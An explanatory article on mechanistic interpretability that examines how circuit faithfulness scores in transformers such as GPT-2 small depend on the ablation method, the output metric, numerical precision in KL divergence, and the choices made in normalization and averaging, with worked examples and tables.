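# How transformer circuit faithfulness scores depend on metric, granularity and input distribution

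## What is a circuit faithfulness score made of?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this work on language models is about circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation that researchers claim produces its behaviour on one narrow task, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit, run the model again, and measure how closely its output matches the intact model's. This measurement is the circuit's faithfulness score, which papers often report as a single percentage.

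The score matters because people study the circuit in place of the model. If the two behave differently, an explanation of the circuit may explain little about the model. But there are several ways to disable part of a model and to compare two outputs, and scores change depending on which ones researchers use.

### The model as a graph

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind GPT and similar models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token position separately. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function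 converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Circuit research relies on a view of the transformer from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which layers communicate through a running total called the residual stream. At each token position, the total starts as the token's own representation. Every attention head and MLP block reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The output of a head in layer 2 is therefore still one term of the sum when a head in layer 9 reads it. This means each component can directly affect every component in later layers, not only those in the next one.

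We can therefore draw the model as a graph. The components, or nodes, are the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects one component's output to one later component. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the components, some of the edges, or both.

GPT-2 small, the model in most of the classic studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, so 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges between components. That figure matches a count in which each head has three inputs (the query, key and value, which together determine which tokens the head draws on and what it copies). With one input per head, there would be 11,611 edges. A circuit with "1% of the edges" could therefore have about 325 edges or about 116, depending on how many inputs each head is given.

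### Clean prompts, corrupt prompts and ablation

When researchers disable a component, the components after it still need some input. Researchers therefore replace the disabled component's activation (the numbers it outputs during a run) with numbers that carry no information about the prompt. This is called ablation.

Most of the methods use a clean prompt, which poses the task, and a matching corrupt prompt, which is changed so that the answer no longer follows. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and the corrupt prompt "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards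 "Paris", those activations carried information about the landmark that the model was using. The experiment can't detect components that only register what the two prompts share, such as being in English or being about a location, because their activations are the same on both prompts and overwriting them changes nothing.

There are three common replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zeros.
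- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of prompts. It erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from a corrupt prompt. It also keeps what the two prompts have in common, but it puts specific wrong information in place of the right information.

Opinions differ on which is best. Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and later components may rely on an earlier one's typical output as if it were a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used means instead. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023) prefer resample ablation, citing an argument that both zeros and means put the model in states it would never reach by itself. Hanna,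 Pezzelle and Belinkov also resample, but they consider means a reasonable alternative and expected similar results from them.

### The IOI circuit and its 87%

The best-known faithfulness score is for a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to finish a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary".

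The clean prompts come from 15 templates, which are sentences with slots for names, places and objects that were filled at random. If A is the correct answer and B is the other person, the names in the sentence above, followed by the answer, are in the order BABA. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The prompts include both orders.

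Their metric was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The corrupt prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, in the order ABC, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so the rule does not apply.

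The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads. Roughly, one group detects that a name has occurred before, a second steers later heads away from that name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. Smaller groups support these or stand in for them, and two heads make the right answer less likely. Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular token positions. The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

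To score it, Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts and mean-ablated every pair of head and position outside the circuit. The details of the mean matter here:

- They averaged over ABC prompts. An average over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is much of what the circuit is supposed to work out. The ABC average still preserves the fact that the sentence calls for a name.
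- They averaged within each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.
- They left the MLP blocks alone. Ablating all of these after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the score describes a set of heads working with the help of all 12 MLP blocks.

With the ablation, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference.

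Circuits other than these 26 heads can also score well. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit, without the stand-in heads and the two contrary heads, and it fell only 0.1 short of the full model. They preferred the larger circuit because of a different test, completeness, which measures whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model does similar damage. The larger circuit did better when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. When they searched for the worst sets to remove, both circuits did badly, with mismatches of up to 3.09 for the larger one.

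### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working back from the logits. Many later circuits were found by algorithms, two of which recur throughout the literature on faithfulness.

The first is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output, replacing the activation on one edge at a time with its value from the corrupt prompt. After each replacement, ACDC measures how far the next-token probabilities are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a preset threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

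Testing edges one by one is slow on large models, so EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupt activations by the gradient of the metric (how much the metric changes in response to a small change at the edge's receiving end), averaged over several blends of the clean and corrupt prompts. The user then builds a circuit of a chosen size from the edges with the largest estimates. Averaging over blends fixes a problem with the earlier method, EAP, which takes the gradient only at the clean prompt. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out, KL divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets an estimate of zero.

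### The choices behind a score

The 87% depends on a series of decisions, most of which another researcher could reasonably have made differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sorts the decisions about ablation into six and treats the choice of output metric as another.

Researchers must first choose the units of the graph, which are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. Some studies use only heads, and others use whole layers, individual MLP neurons, or "sparse features", which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from the model with a separate tool.

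Next comes the question of what to ablate: components, edges or paths. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what one later component receives and leaves the rest alone. In the edge-level test that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use, the input to a component v becomes

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

where the sum runs over all the earlier components with an edge to v. Here z is the earlier component's output in the current run, z′ is its saved output from the corrupt prompt, and i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. With every i at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every i at 0 it is the model on the corrupt prompt. In between, z itself may be partly corrupted, because the earlier component had some of its own inputs replaced. A path is more specific still: it is a whole chain of edges,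 for instance from one head through a particular MLP block to the output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing a circuit path by path is often impractical.

The replacement value can be any of the three above, or an activation from a run with random noise added to the token representations. A circuit may also specify token positions, as the IOI circuit does. The experimenter can then ablate each circuit head everywhere except at its specified positions, or ignore the positions and leave the head intact at every position.

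The last two of the six, direction and set, are easiest to understand together. Direction is a matter of whether one starts from a clean run and destroys information, or starts from a corrupt run and restores it by inserting clean activations. Set is a matter of whether one does this to the circuit or to its complement, meaning everything else. Each combination has a different criterion of success:

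| Starting run | Replace activations in | A good circuit should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | the circuit | destroy performance |
| Clean | everything else | maintain performance |
| Corrupt | the circuit | restore performance |
| Corrupt | everything else | leave the model still failing |

The IOI score belongs in the second row. The score in the third row also compares the result with the full model's good performance, but it is a different test, because restored clean information can leave the circuit's components along edges outside the circuit. In the second row, if the ablation is at the level of edges, clean information can travel only along the circuit's edges.

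The direction of patching also matters for individual components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that works only if both A and B supply it with the right information. Restoring A alone in a corrupt run does nothing, because B still supplies the wrong information, while corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A recovers the behaviour and corrupting A does nothing. Real models contain both arrangements. GPT-2 small has heads that take over the copying of names when an experimenter ablates the usual ones, so the usual heads can look dispensable when corrupted in a clean run but sufficient when restored in a corrupt one.

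The last part of the score is the output metric. Logit difference compares two tokens, KL divergence compares whole next-token distributions, and accuracy measures how often the correct token ranks first. Some tasks have their own metrics.

### Seven studies, seven combinations

Miller and colleagues classified seven well-known studies by the six ablation choices. Besides the IOI and ACDC papers, these are:

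- Vig and colleagues (2020), on gender bias;
- Meng and colleagues (2022), on recalling facts;
- Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), on predicting argument names in the documentation of Python functions ("Docstring");
- Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, on completing a span of years ("Greater-Than");
- a Google DeepMind investigation of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

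The table below follows their classification. "Restore" means inserting clean activations into a corrupt run.

| Study | Units | Replaced item | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias | heads, neurons | component | clean prompt | all | restore | circuit |
| Factual recall | layers | component | clean prompt | specific | restore | circuit |
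| IOI | heads | component (path when searching) | mean | specific | ablate | complement |
| ACDC | heads, MLP blocks | edge | corrupt prompt | all | ablate | complement |
| Docstring | heads | component | clean prompt | all (specific when searching) | restore | circuit |
| Greater-Than | heads, MLP blocks | path | corrupt prompt | all | ablate | complement |
| Sports players | heads, MLP blocks | path | corrupt prompt | specific | ablate | complement |

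No two rows are the same, but some are close. Greater-Than differs from ACDC only in that it replaces paths rather than edges, and from the sports study only in its token positions.

Two of the rows look doubtful. In their own appendix, Miller and colleagues describe the docstring test as resample ablation of everything outside the circuit, but the table lists the opposite direction and the opposite set. Google DeepMind used activations from other athletes' prompts to find the important components, but switched to mean ablation for several of the steps that simplified the circuit. Correcting both rows would still leave seven different combinations. The metrics vary too: logit difference for IOI, KL divergence for ACDC, the share of correct answers for the docstring and sports tasks, and a difference in probabilities for Greater-Than.

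Researchers have not settled on a standard since then. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) mean-ablates neurons and rescales its score so that the empty circuit, with every node ablated, gets 0 and the full model gets 1. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) mean-ablates heads but leaves certain token positions untouched. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) both apply resample ablation to edges, which may suggest some convergence. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, mainly use zero ablation, and they ablate the circuit itself. They measure how much more accuracy falls than when they zero a random set of equal size, and they repeat the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

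So two similar percentages may measure different things. In the Greater-Than study, Hanna and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and took the total probability of two-digit endings above 32 minus the total for the rest. Their circuit kept 89.5% of that difference, slightly more than the 87% for IOI. But they used probabilities instead of logits, and they took replacement activations from individual prompts with a start year ending in "01" instead of using an average. They also fed corrupt information into the MLP blocks along every path outside the circuit, whereas the IOI test did not intervene directly on MLP blocks.

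## How does the choice of output metric change the score?

After an ablation, the experimenter has two sets of logits for each prompt, one from the full model and one from the circuit. The output metric reduces them to a single number. GPT-2 has a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so this number leaves out almost all the information in the logits, and the common metrics leave out different parts of it.

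### Four metrics

Write ℓ(t) for the logit of token t. Its softmax probability is then

P(t) = exp(ℓ(t)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u))

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. If c is the correct token and w is the chosen wrong one, the metrics are:

- Logit difference: ℓ(c) − ℓ(w). This equals the natural logarithm of P(c) / P(w), so it depends only on the ratio between two probabilities.
- Probability: P(c). Some studies subtract the probability of the wrong answers, as the Greater-Than study did.
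- Top-1 accuracy: the share of prompts on which c has the highest logit. A close relative is answer agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same top token, right or wrong.
- KL divergence: Σ P_M(t) · ln(P_M(t) / P_C(t)), summed over all tokens, where M is the full model and C is the circuit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In an example with a three-token vocabulary, the first token is correct and the second is the chosen wrong answer. The full model's logits are (5, 2, 0), and two circuits are meant to match them.

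| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 2, 6) | (5, 4, 0) |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 (100% kept) | 1 (33% kept) |
| Probability of correct token | 0.947 | 0.265 (28% kept) | 0.727 (77% kept) |
| Correct token ranks first | yes | no | yes |
| KL divergence from full model | 0 | 1.23 nats | 0.17 nats |

The full model gives the third token a logit of 0, and circuit A gives it 6. The logit difference doesn't include that token, so circuit A gets a perfect score on that metric. But the sum in the softmax formula rises from about 157 to about 559, which cuts the correct token's probability to 28% of its value in the full model. The KL divergence is 1.23. The first two tokens, which carry 99.4% of the full model's probability, each have a log ratio of ln(559/157), or 1.27, so together they contribute 1.26, and the third token subtracts 0.03.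 Circuit B loses two thirds of the logit difference but does better than circuit A on every other metric.

These results also depend on how each metric is computed. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so weighting by the circuit's probabilities instead of the full model's would change circuit A's score to 3.06 nats. Accuracy depends on which tokens count as possible answers. If only the first two count, circuit A's accuracy rises from 0 to 100%. Restrictions like this are common. The study of athletes, for example, considered only three sports, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

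Some researchers accept a circuit based on its logit difference alone. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, starts with the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until the circuit recovers between 99% and 101% of the logit difference. Circuit A would pass this test, though the study's circuits may be nothing like it.

### What each metric leaves out

Ignoring the other tokens is useful for excluding components that don't help the model choose between the two names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. The head helps the model answer an IOI prompt but not choose between "Mary" and "John", so arguably it isn't part of the IOI circuit. Its effect cancels out in the logit difference, but not in the probability of "Mary".

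Heimersheim and Nanda also argue from the transformer's structure. The logits are a linear function of the residual stream's running total, apart from a normalization step. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.9%.

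In one example, GPT-2 medium is given the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and patched at one layer after another. The rank of the right answer improves sharply near layer 15, as its logit overtakes the last competitors. Its probability rises sharply near layer 17 and then levels off, while the logit difference rises only modestly at that layer. Someone looking for the layer that matters most could pick a different one with each metric.

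Logit difference can mislead in experiments that start from a corrupt prompt. The model is usually confident in the wrong answer, and any change that damages the model tends to flatten its output. This lowers the wrong answer's logit, which improves the logit difference even though the model hasn't recovered any ability to do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately, but they still trust logit difference the most when metrics disagree.

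Accuracy doesn't measure how far the right answer leads the alternatives, so a circuit can lose most of the model's lead and keep 100% accuracy, or lose slightly more and drop to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think this makes accuracy a poor guide when searching for components, since most contribute a little and few change the answer by themselves. They consider it more suitable for testing whether a finished circuit gets the answer right.

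KL divergence compares the circuit's output with the full model's across the whole vocabulary, regardless of which answer is correct. This helps when a circuit omits heads that work against the correct answer, such as the two in the IOI circuit. Omitting them can raise the logit difference to the full model's level or beyond, which looks like success, whereas KL divergence penalizes a mismatch in either direction. However, KL divergence also penalizes changes unrelated to the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses both KL divergence and accuracy, citing some earlier work that prefers KL divergence for its coverage and some that prefers accuracy because KL divergence gives too much weight to irrelevant tokens.

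### Evidence from single components

Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic comparison of these metrics, but they tested single components or small groups of layers, not whole circuits. They started from corrupt prompts, restored some clean activations, and measured how well this recovered the correct answer.

Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, retrieves facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the last piece of "Eiffel Tower", for instance). In one experiment on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda restored the model's MLP outputs five layers at a time at every token position, then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

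| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With either corruption, probability much more strongly supports the idea that the last token is special. With noise, changing the metric also changes which position scores highest. The result held for other window sizes and was also checked on GPT-J.

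Zhang and Nanda's second experiment shows how a probability metric can miss a component entirely. It concerned the IOI circuit's two contrary heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. They corrupted each prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's.

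In the corrupt run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, because a probability can't go below zero. The cutoff for detection was a fall of 0.027, so a head had to remove almost all of that probability to be detected. The layer-11 head caused a fall of 0.022 and went undetected. Logit difference has no such lower limit, and it detected both heads.

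A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, which was too low for the probability metric to detect either head, though logit difference could still detect both. Random noise left the probability at 0.13, which was high enough for the probability metric to detect both heads.

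Probability misses harmful components when the starting probability is close to zero. Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction. Ablating a harmful head on a clean prompt should instead raise the right answer's probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the same problem could arise on prompts where that probability is already close to 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for finding components and consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative.

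### Evidence from whole circuits

Tests of whole circuits suggest that metrics often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda had earlier expected the choice of metric to matter less for a finished circuit, because the question is closer to yes or no and "all metrics should agree".

An early case is the docstring circuit, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. Miller and colleagues scored it by the original study's metric, the percentage of prompts on which the right argument name ranked first, and also by the probability of that name on each prompt. They found that the probability varied widely between prompts, which the percentage hides because each prompt counts as either right or wrong. The percentage also changed considerably with the type of ablation, including whether they ablated components or edges.

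Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compare metrics more directly in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They calculated each circuit's average margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other candidate answers, and normalized it so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The docstring task has 14 candidate answers, but IOI has only two, so its margin is the ordinary logit difference. They also measured answer agreement separately for the prompts that the full model gets right and those it gets wrong.

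| Circuit | Ablation | Margin score | Agreement where model is right | Agreement where model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, the 26 heads found by hand | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, the same heads | resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, found by Edge Pruning | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, 8 heads found by hand | mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, 500 edges found by EAP-IG | mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

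(Edge Pruning is an algorithm that trains a mask over the edges to decide which to keep.)

The hand-found docstring circuit has an almost perfect margin score, yet it gives a different answer on 23% of the prompts that the model gets right. This can happen because the score is an average, so margins that are too large on some prompts can offset negative ones on others. The IOI heads under resample ablation lose over a third of the margin but change only 9% of the model's correct answers, because a margin can shrink a lot without changing sign. Some of the contrast comes from the number of candidate answers, since random guessing would agree with the model on half of the IOI prompts but only 7% of the docstring prompts.

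The last column shows something that would barely change a typical score. GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of those prompts without reproducing any of its errors, and would score higher than the model on accuracy.

Circuits found with KL divergence can also miss most of the model's errors, even though KL divergence compares the circuit with the model's actual output and not with the right answer. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuits that ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning found with this metric reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. One reason is that errors are rare and have little influence on an average. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on the other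 prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors were just cases where the model's margin was so small that any slight disturbance would flip the answer. They compared the errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. This narrowed the gap on several sets of multiple-choice science questions, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit in their main comparison. They also recovered some of the missing behaviour by adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the hand-found IOI circuit. This raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement elsewhere by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit's high logit difference did not reveal that these combinations were missing.

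Accuracy and KL divergence can also give conflicting results. *Circuit Condensation* reports both for models that had extra training to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit. On its grammatical agreement task, the median circuit was right on 77.7% of prompts, against 76.4% for the original model. But this task also had the highest median KL divergence, at 0.254 nats, compared with 0.048 for IOI. The paper's explanation is that ablation can remove distracting signals from outside the circuit, which sharpens the choice between the answers. This improves accuracy but also makes the circuit's output less like the model's.

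### How often do the metrics disagree?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether KL divergence and answer agreement choose the same circuit from a pair. They took circuits that four discovery algorithms had found for IOI, Greater-Than, the docstring task and a task of completing acronyms, and compared circuits of equal size. They used resample ablation for both metrics. (For Greater-Than, they replaced answer agreement with the share of year endings that were late enough.)

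KL divergence gave a better score to the circuit with worse agreement in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. Logit difference and probability difference also reversed the order of some pairs. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change in the logits can flip an answer when two tokens are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may not change it.

They also made circuits by randomly swapping parts of the published circuits for parts outside them, without using a discovery algorithm. Reversals were rarer among these circuits, at 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs. In the reversed pairs, the circuit with the better KL divergence had on average 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points less agreement, depending on the task. Most of these reversals therefore seem to be between fairly similar circuits, although in some the difference in agreement was 5 points or more.

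Geng and colleagues treat answer agreement as the measure of which circuit is better, and call the reversals "misranking". This is debatable because, if the aim is to explain the model's whole output, a circuit with a lower KL divergence may be better even if it changes a few more top answers. Some reversals could also be due to chance, because Geng and colleagues computed the two metrics on separate sets of 100 prompts.

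Other studies found that the metric made little difference. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B while varying the prompts and settings. They report that KL divergence and circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's, were "highly correlated" in all their experiments. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) mainly used logit and probability differences to study how much circuits vary between samples and phrasings. They reached qualitatively the same conclusions with KL divergence.

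These findings are compatible with the reversals, because two metrics can correlate strongly across good and bad circuits and still rank two circuits with similar scores differently. The choice of metric may therefore matter little for a general conclusion, such as that circuits vary with the phrasing of the prompt, but matter more for deciding which of two papers has the more faithful circuit.

Some of the averages that Méloux and colleagues report are also puzzling. For GPT-2 small on IOI, circuits found from resampled prompts had an average error of 11% and a KL divergence of 0.0000012. With paraphrased prompts, the error was only 1%, but the KL divergence was 35 times as high. These averages come from different sets of prompts, so error and KL divergence could still be correlated within each set. On subject-verb agreement, however, the reported KL divergence for the same model is 0 alongside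 errors of 6% to 8%, even though a KL divergence of exactly 0 would mean identical outputs and no errors.

The cause may be how the software calculates or rounds the divergence. By default, the KL function in PyTorch, the standard library for this research, averages over the tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them. For GPT-2, this would make every value about 50,000 times smaller. Correlations within one model wouldn't change, but the values couldn't be meaningfully compared with another paper's.

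### When the KL calculation itself goes wrong

The formula for KL divergence divides by the circuit's probability for each token. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero in theory, but a computer rounds very small ones to zero, which makes the divergence infinite. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a token's logit is roughly 100 below the highest. Wu and colleagues got zeros with the model Pythia-160M, even in 64-bit arithmetic, so they left KL divergence out of their main results.

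Rounding error can also distort small KL divergences, a fault that is harder to notice. When two distributions are almost the same, the formula sums positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, and the remainder can be smaller than the rounding error. The computed value may then be far too large, far too small or even negative, although a true KL divergence is never negative.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how much this matters for circuit research. They ablated edges one at a time, as ACDC does, using Miller and colleagues' software library. They counted an edge's score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

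| Task and model, in 32-bit arithmetic | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Top 1,000 edges correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19.3% | 1,449 | 100% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 45.8% | 3,271 | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 58.8% | 4,401 | 100% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 2.4% | 0 | 100% |

Most of the errors are in scores below about 0.000001. They can change which minor edges pass a very low threshold, but they hardly affect the ranking of important edges. GPT-2 medium does worse than GPT-2 small because its typical edge has a smaller effect.

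Errors are worse at lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges for GPT-2 medium were correct. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits, without first rounding them to probabilities, raised this to 99.9%. However, Yang and colleagues tested the scores of single edges, and whole circuits usually have much larger divergences. The median divergences in *Circuit Condensation*, for instance, range from 0.048 to 0.254 nats, tens of thousands of times above the level at which the 32-bit errors begin.

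## How do normalization and averaging change the score?

KL divergence is 0 whenever two outputs match, on any task and for any model, but no single value of logit difference or probability indicates a match. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.1 could be nearly perfect or very poor, depending on the full model's logit difference on the same prompts. Most papers therefore report the circuit's result as a percentage of the full model's. Researchers then have to choose what counts as 0%, how to combine results across prompts and, if they test circuits of several sizes, how to combine results across sizes.

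### What counts as 0%?

The simplest score is the circuit's result divided by the full model's. Wang and colleagues' 87% is such a ratio. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a ratio of probabilities in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small model on children's stories and looked for the neurons that make it complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". A circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability that the intact model gave it.

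A plain ratio of logit differences is 0% when the circuit has no preference between the right answer and the wrong one. But the model may already lean one way with everything ablated, and the circuit shouldn't get credit or blame for that. Many researchers therefore subtract the empty circuit's result:

normalized score = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to benchmark circuit-finding methods because it gives both 0 and 1 a meaning.

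The table shows how much the zero point can change the score. The full model has a logit difference of 4, and the two circuits have 3 and 1.

| Empty circuit's logit difference | Score of the circuit with 3 | Score of the circuit with 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ignored (plain ratio) | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | −50% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| −4 | 87.5% | 62.5% |

The normalized score also equals 1 − (full − circuit) / (full − empty). For the better circuit, the numerator of this fraction is always 1. The choice of zero point changes only the denominator, which is 2, 4 or 8.

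For the IOI circuit, subtracting the empty circuit's score would probably change little. With every head mean-ablated, nothing can carry the two names to the last position, because MLP blocks work on each position separately. The logit difference should then average about zero over randomly chosen names. Other set-ups are more like the last row, such as edge-level resample ablation with a corrupt prompt that repeats the other name. The empty circuit then gives the corrupt prompt's output, whose logit difference will be about as large as the original prompt's but negative. If we subtract that, a circuit with a logit difference of zero would score 50%.

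The zero point can't change the ranking of circuits that share the same prompts and ablation, because it shifts and stretches all their scores in the same way. It does affect comparisons between papers. The scores of the two circuits in the table differ by 25, 50 or 100 percentage points, depending on the row.

Even two normalized scores may have different zero points. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that uses the full model's result on the corrupt prompt as its zero point. In edge-level resample ablation, an empty circuit gives the same result. But CircuitKIT keeps this zero point when it replaces activations with zeros or means, and an empty circuit needn't score 0 in those tests.

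### Scores above 100% and below 0%

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the ablated components, taken together, reduced the model's preference for the right answer, as the two contrary heads do in the IOI task. Korznikov and colleagues' ratio can exceed 1 for the same reason, but unlike a logit difference, it has an upper limit. In their example, the intact model already gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, so the ratio can't go above 1.02.

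A negative plain ratio means that the circuit prefers the wrong answer, while a negative normalized score means that restoring the circuit's components gives a worse result than the empty circuit. The circuit in the table with a normalized score of −50% still prefers the right answer. A circuit with a logit difference of −1 prefers the wrong answer, but its normalized score would be 37.5% if the empty circuit's logit difference were −4.

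Clipping faithfulness scores to the range from 0 to 100% hides useful information. A circuit that scores 150% would look like a perfect match, and a circuit that reverses the model's preference would look the same as one that does nothing. Clipping also distorts averages. For example, scores of 50% and 150% average 100% before clipping and 75% after it.

Seth and colleagues offer clipping as an option but report signed scores. They describe a value below zero as "a behavioral inversion rather than a measurement error". They give no score if the clean and corrupt results are almost equal or in the wrong order, because the denominator would be close to zero or negative.

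The same problem came up in the comparison with random circuits of equal size. The comparison was meant to show how many times better the real circuit did, but the random circuit's result was zero or negative in 7 of 12 combinations of model and task. Those cases are marked with a symbol instead of a number.

### Dividing before or after averaging

Most test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts. One option is to average the logit differences first and then divide, which gives a ratio of means. The other is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages, which gives a mean of ratios. These can be very different, as in this example with three prompts:

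| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
| Mean | 2.37 | 2.47 | 427% |

The ratio of means is 2.47 / 2.37, or about 104%, while the mean of ratios is 427%. The reason is that a ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the percentages, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference:

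Σ circuit / Σ full = Σ [ (full / Σ full) × (circuit / full) ]

Prompt 3 has a weight of 0.1 / 7.1, or 1.4%, in the ratio of means, but one third in the mean of ratios.

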